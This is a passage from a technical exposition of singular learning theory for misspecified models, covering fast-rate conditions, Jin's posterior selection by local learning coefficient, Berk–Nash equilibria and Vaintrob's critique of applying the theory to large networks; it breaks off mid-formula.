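The average of two networks with H hidden units is a network with up to 2H units, and usually no network of width H can compute the same function. A class of fixed-width networks is therefore not convex in general, and some targets have more than one best fit, as with the sigmoid unit's plateau.

Even in a non-convex class, some targets are not near a tie. The hidden unit v·tanh(wx) belongs to a non-convex class, but it still satisfies the condition with κ = 1 when the target is x². Convexity guarantees the fast rate for every target, whereas for a network one has to examine the particular target.

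A learner can also replace a non-convex class with its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members. Lee and colleagues show that learning the hull needs little more data than their worst-case bound for the original class. The hull also fits at least as well. For networks with a limit on the total size of their outgoing weights, the hull consists of networks of every width under the same limit, together with the functions these networks approach.

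Recent work on networks usually assumes more about the loss or accepts a weaker guarantee. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) studies fine-tuning a large network by adding a low-rank matrix to its weights. It assumes that the expected loss rises at least as fast as a constant times the squared distance from the best such matrix, and derives κ = 1 from this. The resulting C is inversely proportional to the assumed constant. If the loss has a flat direction, the constant is zero and the argument gives no bound, although the condition itself may still hold.

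Sahoo, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions*, avoid any assumption about curvature. Flow matching trains a network to compute velocities that carry random noise to realistic data. Measuring K by squared error, they use the inequality

average of δ² ≤ 2K + 4 × (the best network's squared error against the true velocity).

This holds for every squared-loss regression, whether or not the model is convex, because the squared distance between two functions is at most twice the sum of their squared distances from a third function.

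The last term comes from misspecification. If P is the number of weights, their bound on the average of δ² has two parts: a term of order P/n, ignoring logarithms and a constant that depends on the loss, and eight times the best network's error. More data cannot reduce the second part. The bound is therefore informative for a network that nearly fits the truth, but on Watanabe's curve, where the squared misfit is 1, the term 4 exceeds every distance of interest near the optimum. The analysis also assumes that training finds the lowest possible training loss.

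### The central condition and mixtures

In the realisable case, the bound on f² came from the fact that the average of e^(−f) is 1. The *central condition* of van Erven and colleagues keeps a weaker form of this fact. It requires some η > 0 such that, for every w,

average under q of exp(−η·f(x,w)) ≤ 1.

A realisable model satisfies the central condition with η = 1. Van Erven and colleagues observe that extending standard convergence proofs for Bayesian methods to misspecified models requires changing only the step that tacitly uses this condition. For bounded losses, the central condition is equivalent, up to constants, to the Bernstein condition with κ = 1, and η is of order 1/C.

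For log loss with η = 1, the condition means that no mixture of the model's distributions predicts better than p0. It therefore fails in both worked examples of the previous section, where the posterior mixture predicts better than p0.

It also fails for the normal model of variance 1 with data of variance 4, even though that model has relatively finite variance. The central condition holds here only for η up to 1/4. Averaging the model's distributions over a normal distribution of means with variance 3 reproduces the truth exactly, which removes the whole gap of 0.81. The Bayes loss still follows the ordinary λ/n law, because the posterior narrows around w = 0 and cannot keep such a wide mixture. So the convex hull can contain a mixture that improves on the model without changing the learning curve. In both worked examples of failure, the posterior stays spread out enough for averaging to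 matter at leading order.

Mixtures also remove most of the excess loss caused by near ties. With two distributions and equal prior weights, the integral in the free energy is at least half the likelihood of the better distribution, so F_n ≤ nL_n(w0) + log 2. Since F_n is the total loss of the successive Bayes predictions, their average expected loss over the first 10,000 observations is at most 0.00007 above L0, whatever Δ is. The proper learner in the earlier example could have an expected excess loss of 0.0017 after that many observations.

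The Bernstein and central conditions are not equivalent when losses are unbounded. Let the normal model have any real mean w, and let the true mean be 0 and the true variance 1. Then K = w²/2 and the average of f² is w² + w⁴/4, so the ratio of the average of f² to K grows without limit as |w| grows, and the Bernstein condition fails for κ = 1. The sample mean still achieves the fast rate, with an expected excess of 1/(2n), because parameters with large |w| fit so badly that the learner would hardly ever choose them. These parameters don't violate the central condition, since a large positive f only makes exp(−ηf) smaller. Watanabe's theorems avoid the problem by assuming that W is bounded.

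The reverse can happen when the data have heavy tails. For squared loss and a mean restricted to a bounded interval, van Erven and colleagues consider data whose density falls off like z^(−6). The average of exp(−ηf) is then infinite for every η, but the fourth moment is finite and the Bernstein condition holds.

### Constants and parameter geometry

A typical bound in the theory of fast rates holds with a stated probability for every sample size n and does not require the loss to be analytic. Singular learning theory describes the limit of large n and needs stronger assumptions, but it gives the leading term exactly. Under relatively finite variance, the universal law gives exact constants where a fast-rate bound gives only "at most of order 1/n".

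The two theories also measure complexity differently. Fast-rate bounds depend on the set of functions in the class, or on a rough proxy, such as P, for the size of the class. Van Erven and colleagues count it as an advantage that their conditions do not depend on how one parameterises the class. In singular learning theory the parameterisation matters, because together with the prior it determines the volume of nearly optimal parameters.

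For example, take two models made up of normal distributions with variance 1, where the mean is w in the first and w³ in the second, and w is uniform between −1 and 1 in both. The models contain the same distributions, so empirical risk minimisation makes the same predictions in both. If the true mean is 0, its expected excess loss is about 1/(2n). The excess loss K is then w²/2 in the first model and w⁶/2 in the second, so λ is 1/2 in the first and 1/6 in the second. The Bayes loss is therefore about 1/(2n) above L0 in the first model and 1/(6n) in the second. The second model does better because its uniform prior on w puts far more probability on means near zero. If the true mean were 0.5, λ would be 1/2 in both models and this advantage would disappear.

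## Which of the equally good parameters the posterior chooses

Parameter geometry also determines where the posterior ends up when many parameters are equally good. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that even when the model does not contain the truth, under certain conditions the posterior still settles into the set of parameters with the lowest expected loss among those the prior allows. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for infinite-dimensional models, where how fast the posterior converges depends on how rich the model is and how much prior probability lies near the optimum.

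Berk's theorem does not determine how the posterior divides its weight within this set, and Berk gave an example in which the division never converges. This happens when two distributions tie for best, because the posterior odds between them follow a random walk. But if all the best parameters give the same distribution, they fit every sample equally well, so the posterior weight near each depends on the volume of nearly optimal parameters around it.

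The choice doesn't affect predictions of further data from the same source, but it matters if someone interprets the parameters or uses them to predict what would happen under other conditions.

### Selection by volume

Jin refines Berk's theorem for the case where several parameters are tied for best. The posterior's choice among them depends on the local learning coefficient (LLC), the volume exponent near each one. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) is about measuring the LLC in networks.

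Jin assumes that the parameter set is bounded, convex and defined by analytic inequalities, and that the prior density is smooth and positive throughout it. Every distribution in the model must allow the same outcomes as the true one, f must be analytic in the parameter, and K must not be zero everywhere. Two further assumptions hold automatically in realisable problems but can fail otherwise. All the best parameters must give the same distribution, and the variance must be relatively finite near them, which Jin calls renormalisability.

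Under these assumptions, the posterior concentrates on whichever of the best parameters have the lowest LLC. With probability one, the posterior probability outside any neighbourhood of these parameters eventually falls below n^(−r) for some r > 0. No smaller closed set has this property.

The proof compares how much each region contributes to the integral in the free energy. Write t for nK(w). Near the optimal set the standard form gives nK_n = t − √t·ξ_n, and since √t·ξ_n is at most (t + ξ_n²)/2,

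nK_n ≥ t/2 − ξ_n²/2.

Noise can therefore multiply a region's contribution by at most exp(ξ_n²/2). The law of the iterated logarithm, which bounds the largest fluctuations of a growing sum, implies that |ξ_n| eventually stays below a constant times √(log log n), so the noise factor is at most a power of log n. Up to powers of log n, a neighbourhood of a parameter with the lowest LLC, λ_min, contributes n^(−λ_min), while the region outside the neighbourhoods of all such parameters contributes at most n^(−λ′) for some λ′ > λ_min. The theorem follows from the ratio of these two contributions.

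This argument fails without the bound on f². Suppose one part of the parameter set traces Watanabe's curve, and a separate part reaches the same best distribution with a lower λ and well-behaved noise. On the curve, the noise lowers the free energy by 0.495·n^(1/3) on average, which outweighs any difference in λ log n for large enough n. The posterior would then favour the curve, despite its higher λ.

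The LLC does not depend on the prior, provided the prior's density is smooth and positive. It also does not change under any analytic change of parameters whose inverse is analytic. Replacing w by w³, which changed λ in the previous section, does not meet this condition because the cube root is not analytic at zero.

### A line of solutions against a single point

Jin's main example is a worker with a disappointing career who wonders whether to blame ability or circumstances. The parameters are ability a and circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. In each period the worker observes two measures of success, which the model takes to be normal with variance 1 and means a(c − ½) and a(a − c). The true means are both zero, so

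K(a, c) = ½a²[(c − ½)² + (a − c)²].

The model reproduces the data perfectly (K = 0) on the whole line a = 0, where the worker has no ability and circumstances are irrelevant. It also does so at the isolated point a = c = ½, where circumstances exactly cancel the worker's ability.

Near the line, K grows like a², so the parameters with K ≤ ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and the LLC is 1/2. Near the isolated point, K grows quadratically in both directions, so the parameters with K ≤ ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, and the LLC is 1. By Jin's theorem, the posterior concentrates on the line, and the worker comes to believe they lack ability.

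With a uniform prior, the strip contributes about 2.39/√n to the average of exp(−nK) and the disc about 25.1/n, so the odds in favour of the line are about 0.095√n. Sampling noise multiplies these odds by a random factor that stays bounded in probability.

The odds are about 9.5 to 1 after 10,000 observations and 95 to 1 after a million. Below about 110 observations, the isolated point has the larger share because its disc is broad. The posterior thus selects by volume much more slowly than by fit. A difference of 0.01 in expected loss changes the odds by a factor of about 10⁴³ over 10,000 observations.

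### Coincidences, and how loosely they may hold

Jin divides the best parameters into finitely many connected pieces, called *narratives*, each with a constant LLC. Near any of its points, a narrative consists of the parameters that satisfy certain equations, which Jin calls coincidences. The line requires one coincidence, a = 0, and the isolated point requires two, c = ½ and a = c.

Each coincidence also has a *robustness* ρ, which measures how loosely it may hold. If violating a coincidence by a small amount δ raises the loss in proportion to δ^(2ρ), then K ≤ ε allows a violation of order ε^(1/(2ρ)). When the coincidences contribute separately to the loss, multiplying these widths gives the volume, so

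λ = ½ Σ 1/ρ,

with one term for each coincidence. More coincidences increase λ and greater robustness reduces it. If the loss is not a simple sum, bounding it above and below by such sums gives bounds on λ. Jin also treats losses that rise only when several coincidences fail together, and replaces the sum with the solution of a linear programme.

For quadratic losses ρ = 1, and λ is half the number of coincidences, which favours the simplest explanation. But robustness can reverse this. If the squares inside the bracket of K are replaced by (c − ½)^(2k) and (a − c)^(2k), the line still has λ = 1/2, but both coincidences at the isolated point have ρ = k, so λ = 1/k there. The two explanations have equal λ when k = 2, and the posterior concentrates at the isolated point when k is 3 or more. In another variant of the example, an arbitrarily small misspecification changes which explanation the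 posterior favours.

The formula also applies to mixture models with too many components. An economist might sort workers into types that differ in their average outcomes, and allow for more types than there are. The model can fit the truth by giving a surplus type a share of zero, or by making it a copy of a real type. A zero share is one coincidence with ρ = 1 and adds 1/2 to λ. A copy must match the original in each of D outcomes, which takes D coincidences. Each of these has ρ = 2, because separating two copies slightly while keeping their mean fixed changes the distribution only to second order, so the copy adds D/4 to λ.

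With one outcome, the posterior favors parameters that make the surplus types copies of other types. With two, the LLC does not determine whether the posterior favors copies or zero shares. With three or more, the posterior gives the surplus types a share of zero, and the economist learns how many types there are only in this case. These results require a prior that is smooth and positive even at zero shares.

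### Ties between crossing lines

When two sets of solutions have the same LLC, the posterior can still favour the one with higher multiplicity. In one of Jin's examples, the worker observes a single normal outcome with mean 0 and variance 1, but the model gives it mean ac and variance 2, so the model is misspecified. Here K = ¼a²c², which is zero on the lines a = 0 and c = 0. Both lines have λ = 1/2, but m = 2 where they cross, which gives a neighbourhood of the crossing an extra factor of log n in the posterior.

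Noise could offset this factor. If σ² is the largest ratio of the variance of f to K near a given parameter, fluctuations can contribute a factor of about (log n)^(σ²/2). Jin proves that the posterior probability near a parameter goes to zero if its m + σ²/2 is below the highest m among the parameters with the lowest LLC. Along the lines, m and σ² are both 1, so m + σ²/2 is 1.5. This is less than the crossing's m of 2, so the posterior concentrates on the crossing, and the worker ends up believing that ability and circumstances are both zero.

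If the model had the correct variance, σ² would be 2 and this test would be inconclusive, although a direct calculation gives the same answer. The test is also inconclusive for the hidden unit with target x², because misfit raises σ² above 2 along both of its lines.

The posterior concentrates on a crossing extremely slowly. With a uniform prior and ac of order 1/√n, a is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1/√n and 1. The probability that a or c exceeds 0.1 is then roughly 4/log₁₀ n. This probability is still about a half after 100 million observations, and it would take about 10⁴⁰ observations to fall to a tenth.

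### Minima at the boundary

The bound λ ≤ d/2 was stated earlier for a minimum inside the parameter set. In a realisable problem, it also holds for a minimum on the boundary if the set is convex. Watanabe's argument for renormalisability shows that, when the problem is realisable, K is about half the average of f² near the optimum, so K grows at most quadratically even from a boundary point.

If the model is misspecified, the loss can rise linearly from the boundary. Take normal distributions with variance 1 and mean w between 0 and 1, and suppose the true mean is −0.5. The best choice is w = 0, and

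K(w) = ½(w + 0.5)² − ½(0.5)² = w/2 + w²/2.

The loss has a nonzero slope at w = 0, where the parameter set ends. K ≤ ε therefore means that w is at most about 2ε, so λ = 1, twice the ordinary value for one parameter. The free energy contains log n where BIC would have ½ log n, and the expected Bayes loss exceeds L0 by about 1/n instead of 1/(2n). If the true mean were 0, the best parameter would still be w = 0, but K would be w²/2 and λ would be 1/2.

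In Jin's terms, a linear loss has ρ = 1/2, and each parameter that sits at the boundary with a linear loss adds 1 to λ. If all d parameters do this at the boundary of a box, λ = d. Jin proves that λ cannot exceed d on a convex parameter set. The example satisfies the relatively finite variance condition, because f² is of order w² while K is of order w.

### When the learner's actions shape the data

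So far the data have come from a fixed source. Now suppose that an agent chooses an action in each period, and that the action affects what the agent observes. Parameters that fit the data from one action equally well may give different predictions for other actions, so which of them the posterior concentrates on can change what the agent does.

Economists call an action a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if it is the best choice under some belief confined to the parameters that best fit the data the action generates. Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) shows that behaviour that is not such an equilibrium cannot last. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto's *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) uses a broader notion of equilibrium. The two notions coincide when agents consider only immediate payoffs and, for each action, a single distribution in the model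 best fits the data.

Jin's *singular equilibrium* narrows the permitted beliefs to the best parameters with the lowest LLC. If an agent has a positive probability of eventually playing one action forever, that action must be a singular equilibrium. Jin also characterises stability, showing that learning converges to an action with high probability from every prior that sufficiently favours the action's selected parameters if and only if the action is the unique best choice at each of those parameters.

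An equilibrium can disappear if the worker can either stay in the present job or pay 0.05 to move to a similar one, for which the model's threshold is ¼ instead of ½. The payoff is the sum of the two measures, so the worker expects a(a − ½) from staying and a(a − ¼) − 0.05 from moving. Both jobs actually yield zero on average before the moving cost.

A worker who moves and believes that a = c = ¼ expects −0.05 from moving and −0.0625 from staying. This belief fits the data from the new job perfectly, so moving is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But the line a = 0 fits those data just as well and has a lower LLC. As the posterior shifts to that line, the worker comes to see moving as an expense with no benefit and goes back to the old job.

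Sometimes no action can last. Suppose the alternative is a role in which ability is a handicap, with modelled means 2(½ − a) and c − ½ and a cost of 0.1. A worker who stays in the old role comes to believe that a = 0, which makes the new role look better by at least 0.4. If the worker moves, the data fit only a = c = ½, which makes the old role look better by 0.1. So no singular equilibrium exists and the worker never settles, even though the model is realisable, with true values a = c = ½.

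The theorem does not determine how often the worker switches. In this example, staying increases the odds on a = 0 only in proportion to √n, while each observation from the new role divides them by about e^(1/2). If we ignore noise and planning ahead, the total number of observations has to grow about 2.7-fold between moves, so the worker would move only about 14 times in the first million periods.

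Jin shows that in realisable problems, singular equilibria exist for all true parameters except possibly a set with prior probability zero. The same cycle also occurs if the new role's threshold for c differs from ½. No single parameter then fits both roles, and the model is misspecified.

A misspecified example shows how a linear loss affects behaviour. A person who underestimates their own ability must either make D decisions or take a default that requires no effort. When all the decisions are right, two explanations fit equally well. One is that each decision is exactly right, which requires D coincidences with a quadratic loss in each, so λ = D/2. The other requires only one coincidence, that the stakes are zero and wrong decisions do no harm. Results are already better than the person's model predicts, and positive stakes combined with wrong decisions would lower the prediction further,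 so the loss rises linearly with the stakes and λ = 1.

When an underconfident person faces three or more decisions, the posterior concentrates on zero stakes. Effort then seems useless, and the person returns to the default even though the right decisions are a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Two decisions give a tie, and with one decision the right choice can last. If the person judged their ability correctly, the loss would rise quadratically with the stakes and λ would be 1/2, so the posterior would concentrate on zero stakes with as few as two decisions.

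Jin also applies the theory to a bank that uses a network with one hidden unit, v·tanh(w·x), to predict its profit on a loan, where x lists at least three characteristics of the applicant. The true average profit is zero for every kind of applicant. The bank can lend to everyone or pay to restrict lending to two kinds of applicant. If it restricts lending, its data are consistent with weights that predict zero profit on those two kinds and losses on everyone else, which would make the restriction seem worthwhile. But these weights must satisfy two equations, w·x = 0 for each of the two kinds, while v = 0 is a single equation. The posterior therefore concentrates on v = 0, which predicts zero profit on every loan, so the restriction cannot last.

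This prediction assumes that the bank uses the exact posterior. Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

### Several best distributions

Jin extends the results to the case where finitely many distributions tie for best, which *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* analysed for the free energy. Under a similarly weakened bound on f², the posterior concentrates on the union of the sets of lowest-LLC parameters for each of these distributions.

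The posterior returns to near certainty about each distribution infinitely often. An action can therefore last only if, for every distribution, it is a best choice under some belief about that distribution's selected parameters, so one supporting belief is no longer enough.

Jin conjectures that the LLC could determine which of the tied distributions the posterior favors if the agent raised the likelihood to a power below 1. A fixed power would only rescale the differences of order √n, so the power would have to shrink roughly as fast as 1/√n for a term of order log n to outweigh them.

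In a related result, an agent who switches between two realisable models according to how much probability each has assigned to the data eventually keeps the one with the lower learning coefficient. Jin leaves open the misspecified case, games between several learners, and data that are not independent. There is also no general description of the smallest set on which the posterior concentrates when LLCs tie, because this depends on the size of the fluctuations relative to the powers of log n.

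## Small misspecification and finite data in large networks

The learning coefficient λ describes the limit of infinite data. An arbitrarily small misfit between the model and the truth can change its value, even if the misfit is too small to detect in any realistic sample. For a large network trained on finite data, the limiting value of λ may therefore be the wrong number to use.

### A coefficient that jumps

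Take the normal distributions with variance 1 and mean −w², and let the data come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean τ. If τ is zero or positive, the best parameter is w = 0 and

K(w) = ½(τ + w²)² − ½τ² = w⁴/2 + τw².

At τ = 0 the model contains the truth and K is of fourth order, so λ = 1/4. For every τ > 0, however small, the quadratic term dominates near w = 0, so λ = 1/2. For τ < 0 the model again contains the truth, at w = ±√|τ|, and λ is also 1/2. The average of f² is K² + w⁴, which is at most K² + 2K, so the variance is relatively finite for every τ ≥ 0. The jump in λ is therefore not caused by the failures of relatively finite variance described earlier.

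Now let τ = 0.01. The gap L0 − S is τ²/2, or 0.00005 per observation. On a sample with mean x̄, the excess loss is w⁴/2 + x̄w², so τ affects it only through x̄. The standard error of x̄ is 1/√n, which equals τ when n = 1/τ² = 10,000. On much smaller samples, the misfit is hard to distinguish from noise in x̄.

The table gives n times the amount by which the expected Bayes loss exceeds L0, computed by numerical integration with a wide, flat prior. This number approaches λ as n goes to infinity.

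| Observations | n × (expected Bayes loss − L0) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 |

At any fixed sample size, the free energy changes smoothly with τ, and only the limit of large n is discontinuous. Once n is far above 1/τ², the average of exp(−nK) over the prior is proportional to 1/√(nτ), so the free energy contains ½ log n + ½ log τ. The second term, which is −2.3 for τ = 0.01, belongs to the formula's O(1) remainder. That remainder is bounded for each fixed τ but not as τ goes to zero. At n = 1/τ², the two terms add up to ¼ log n, the value for τ = 0.

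Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, found a similar transition in a model with more parameters. Its output is a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)), where the e_j are fixed orthonormal functions, and it is singular where a = 0 or all the b_j are zero. They placed the truth inside the model, at a divergence of c/n from the singular distribution. As c grows, n times the excess Bayes loss moves from 1/2, the singular value, to N/2. For large c it is about

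N/2 − (N − 1)(N − 3)/(4c).

With N = 6 and c = 50, this is 2.93, close to the regular value of 3. For N = 2 or 3, the coefficient rises above the regular value before settling, but for N ≥ 4 it stays below that value at every distance.

In both examples, the effect of the misfit depends on n times a divergence. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1, a general bound shows why. Suppose the true function differs from some function in the model by a residual r, and let g be half the average of r². Let K₀(w) be the excess loss of w if that model function were the truth. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the misfit changes this excess loss by at most 2√(g·K₀(w)). Typical posterior parameters have nK₀ of about λ, so their total loss changes by at most about 2√(λng). This change is small compared with λ when ng is far below λ, however many parameters the network has. For λ = 1,000 and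 g = 0.0001, the realisable coefficient should therefore remain a good guide until n approaches 10 million.

### A misfit that reverses the posterior's choice

Jin constructed an example in which the jump changes what a learner comes to believe. The worker with ability a and circumstances c now observes three outcomes, each normal with variance 1. In one version, the model gives them means a(c − ½)³, a(a − c)³ and −a²(a − c)², while the true means are 0, 0 and τ. The third outcome is a penalty for a mismatch between ability and circumstances. If τ is positive, the worker actually receives a reward, which the model cannot produce. Then

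K = ½a²[(c − ½)⁶ + (a − c)⁶] + ½a⁴(a − c)⁴ + τa²(a − c)².

For every τ ≥ 0, the best parameters are the line a = 0 and the isolated point a = c = ½. The line has an LLC of 1/2 for all τ. Near the point, K is of sixth order in c − ½. It is of fourth order in a − c if τ = 0 and of second order if τ > 0. The LLC of the point is therefore 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 if τ = 0 and 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3 if τ > 0. By Jin's selection theorem, the posterior concentrates on the point when the model is correct (τ = 0) and on the line when it is wrong by any amount (τ > 0).

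Seeing the reversal would take an enormous amount of data. The odds on the point grow like n^(1/12) if τ = 0, and the odds on the line grow like n^(1/6) if τ is positive, so a thousand times as much data multiplies them by only 1.8 and 3.2, respectively. For a million observations, rough integration with a uniform prior, ignoring sampling noise, gives odds of about 2 to 1 for the point if τ = 0 and about 1.3 to 1 for the line if τ = 0.01. In this example, the theorem predicts the limit correctly but is of little use with a million observations.

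*Patterning* (2026) describes a partial parallel in trained networks. Some networks had learned to classify strings of brackets by checking whether the brackets nest properly, and others by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Adding strings designed to be hard for the nesting rule raised the estimated LLC of the nesting networks and barely changed that of the counting networks. A second change to the data was meant to raise the LLC of the counting networks, but it lowered the LLC of all the networks, especially the nesting ones.

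### Vaintrob's criticism

Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher at Principles of Intelligence, argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that realistic networks are usually far from the limit that singular learning theory describes. Vaintrob accepts that the theory is exact for a fixed network as n goes to infinity, but objects to assuming that this limit explains measurements on real networks.

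The objection has three parts. First, exact singularities are rare. A researcher might explain a network by an idealised solution with a singular loss, but the real network only approximates that solution, for instance by using sigmoids to imitate a polynomial. If some approximation error remains at infinite n, it will normally make the true loss non-singular, as τ does above. Second, the theory keeps the number of parameters fixed as n grows, whereas real networks have very many parameters relative to their data. Third, in the worst case, the sample size needed to guarantee the theory's prediction is exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

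A simple example shows how an exponential sample size can arise even without misfit. Suppose that K is the square of a product of d weights, each uniform between −1 and 1, as in a chain of d linear units with a target of zero. With x = ½ log(1/ε), the prior volume is

V(ε) = ε^(1/2) · (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(d−1)/(d−1)!).

The last term gives λ = 1/2 and m = d, but it dominates only when x is well above d. With 20 weights, it makes up half the sum only when n = 1/ε reaches about 10³¹. After a million observations, more than 99.99 per cent of the prior mass still has K ≤ 1/n, so the data have hardly constrained the weights.

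Vaintrob concedes that worst-case bounds of this kind are often too pessimistic in practice. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* found that estimated coefficients match exact theoretical values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. This match would be impossible if these networks needed exponentially many observations. However, the theoretical values are for targets the networks can realise, so the match does not answer the objection about small misfits.

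### A matrix with no clear rank

Vaintrob supports the criticism with two cases. One is a two-layer linear network that approximates a fixed matrix M by a product of two smaller matrices. The network is a simplified model of low-rank adaptation and of part of how a larger network learns a weight matrix. The outcome depends on the singular values of M, which measure the strengths of M's independent rank-one pieces. Singular learning theory gives a simple description of the outcome if some singular values are exactly zero and the sample size n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest non-zero one.

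In weight matrices from real networks, most of the singular values instead follow a power law: the i-th is about i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. Vaintrob reports that applying the theory with all values below some cut-off set to zero fails to give even the right power law for the free energy, but leaves out most of the calculation. A rough version follows.

Let M be an N × N matrix, let the product have rank at most H, with H much smaller than N, and let the data be n copies of M with noise of variance 1 in each entry. Each rank-one piece is a product of two vectors with N entries each. A piece that is present in M adds about N to λ, because the data must determine nearly all 2N entries. A piece that is absent adds about N/2, because only one of the two vectors has to be near zero. With k pieces present, λ is about N(H + k)/2.

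Learning the i-th piece lowers the total loss by n·i^(−2α)/2 and costs about N/2 in complexity, ignoring logarithms. The number of learned pieces is therefore about

k(n) = (n/N)^(1/(2α)).

With α = 0.4, N = 4,000 and H = 400, this gives 18 pieces at n = 40,000 and 316 at n = 400,000. The effective λ rises from about 0.8 million to 1.4 million and is not stable over any wide range of n in between. Because the free energy accumulates λ(n) as log n increases, its rank-dependent part grows like the number of pieces k(n), here as n^1.25. With a fixed cut-off, that part would grow like log n. The pieces not yet learned add further losses proportional to n.

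Moving the cut-off would not help, because the spectrum has no gap. When the cut-off is at the 316th value, n·i^(−2α) is within a factor of ten of the threshold for every value from the 18th to the 400th, so these values are neither negligible nor clearly learned. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives similar behaviour for a power-law spectrum of patterns in language, where the number of learned patterns grows as a power of the amount of data and the patterns near the cut-off contribute at leading order. The data term of the loss can then fall more slowly than 1/n, which is consistent with the exponents of 0.095 to 0.37 published for language models.

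k stops growing once the network has learned all H pieces, which happens when n is about N·H^(2α), or 480,000 in this example. Beyond this point λ is nearly constant again. The sample size needed in this case therefore grows as a power of the matrix dimensions, not exponentially.

If M has more than H non-zero singular values, the network is also misspecified, and the Hth and (H+1)th largest values are nearly equal. Turning the Hth fitted component slightly towards the omitted (H+1)th changes the distribution much more than the loss. The ratio of the average of f² to K is then about 2H/α, which is 2,000 here, compared with close to 2 in a realisable problem. The variance is still relatively finite, but the constant is so large that sampling noise continues to matter at much larger sample sizes.

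Vaintrob also says that the example could mislead if the values that don't follow the power law matter most, or if low-rank factorisation is a poor model of learning in general.

### Modular addition and the distribution of neurons

Vaintrob's other case is addition modulo a prime P. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) studied a network on this task with N hidden units that square their inputs. They assumed the network is trained by noisy gradient descent until its weights follow a Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian prior and observation noise σ².

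Their method is *mean-field theory*, which physicists use for systems of many weakly interacting parts. In a wide network, removing one neuron barely changes the output, so each neuron responds only to the error left by all the others together. To leading order, the posterior then treats the neurons as independent draws from one distribution, with density proportional to exp(−S(w)). For a network with a single output,

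S(w) = |w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/2N) · [Σ t(x_μ) φ(w·x_μ)]².

Here φ is the activation function, σ_w² and σ_a² set the sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights under the prior, and t(x_μ) is the average remaining error on input x_μ, divided by σ². Neurons that respond strongly to the remaining error are more probable. But the remaining error depends on the distribution of neurons, so that distribution has to be consistent with the error it produces.

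For modular addition, the symmetries of the task reduce the remaining error to a single unknown number. Rubin and colleagues solved for it numerically with P = 401 and N = 1,000. Lowering σ² has much the same effect as adding data. At σ² of about 0.227, neurons tuned to particular wave frequencies appear among the untuned ones, and by about 0.175 almost all are tuned. The remaining error falls by 30 per cent between these two values. Rubin and colleagues call this a first-order phase transition with a mixed phase, like water droplets forming in vapour.

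Vaintrob infers that, to first order, the free energy is N times a per-neuron quantity, calculated by integrating over the distribution of neurons, and does not come from a basin around any singular solution. Unlike λ, this quantity need not be rational. The network computes nearly correct sums because the random contributions of many neurons average out. In the discussion of *Mean field sequence*, by Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan, the error from drawing N neurons at random is estimated at about log N/√N on almost all inputs, so the approximation does not need exponentially many neurons.

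The experimental evidence for the theory is less direct for modular addition than Vaintrob implies by calling the theory confirmed. Rubin and colleagues tested their predictions by training 200 networks at each of several sizes on a different task, learning a cubic polynomial, and found that agreement improved as the networks grew. For modular addition, they found their numerical solution consistent with earlier experiments. Their calculation uses all P² pairs of numbers, leaving none held out to measure generalisation, and includes a sixth-power weight penalty that they chose to simplify the mathematics.

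The mean-field calculation and the free energy formula describe different limits. Singular learning theory keeps the network fixed while n grows. In the polynomial experiments, the smallest network had 105,000 input weights for 3,000 observations. The scaling rule multiplies the width and the number of observations by β and the input dimension by √β, so the number of weights per observation grows as √β. For modular addition, the number of weights per pair starts at about 7.5 and grows as β^1.5. In an idealised setting, Vaintrob expects the mean-field prediction to hold until n is exponential in the number of neurons.

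The LLC calculated by Cullen and colleagues for the same architecture applies in the other limit, where the number of distinct units is fixed and n grows. Both calculations predict a first-order transition. In the LLC calculation, the posterior moves between regions of parameter space, while in the other, the distribution of individual neurons changes. Because the two calculations apply in different limits, the success of one is not evidence against the other. Which is more relevant to a real network depends on which limit the network is closer to.

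### Symmetries and effective distributions

Some singular structure remains however poorly the model fits the truth. Inserting an invertible H × H matrix and its inverse between the two factors of a matrix product changes the weights along H² directions without changing the product. These directions are flat for every target, so they reduce λ whether or not the model contains the truth. Vaintrob acknowledges such symmetries but considers their effect small compared with the effects researchers measure. This is true for the modular addition network, where rescaling removes one direction out of 3P per unit. In the matrix example, the symmetry accounts for 5 per cent of the weights when N = 4,000 and H = 400, but half of them when H = N.

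Singularities that do not come from symmetry can also remain when the model is misspecified. Replacing −w² with −w⁴ in the first example of this section gives K = w⁸/2 + τw⁴. Then λ is 1/8 at τ = 0 and 1/4 for every positive τ, so it is below the regular value of 1/2 for a whole range of true distributions. This parameterisation is artificial, but it shows that a small misfit need not make a model regular. Whether singularities are exceptional depends on the losses an architecture can produce as well as on what is typical among all possible functions.

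A partial reply to Vaintrob is to let the coefficient depend on how finely one examines the loss. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) split the distribution of text into patterns called *modes*, ordered by singular value. For example, a pair of tokens that occur only with each other forms a mode whose singular value is the square root of the pair's probability. Discarding the modes with singular values below a cut-off leaves an *effective distribution*. They prove that one cannot use LLC estimates to distinguish the effective distribution from the true one if the network is insensitive enough to the discarded modes.

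Their bound shows how much insensitivity this takes. With settings they used for a language model of 6.9 billion parameters, the two LLC estimates differ by at most about

10QA/(30 − M) + 20B.

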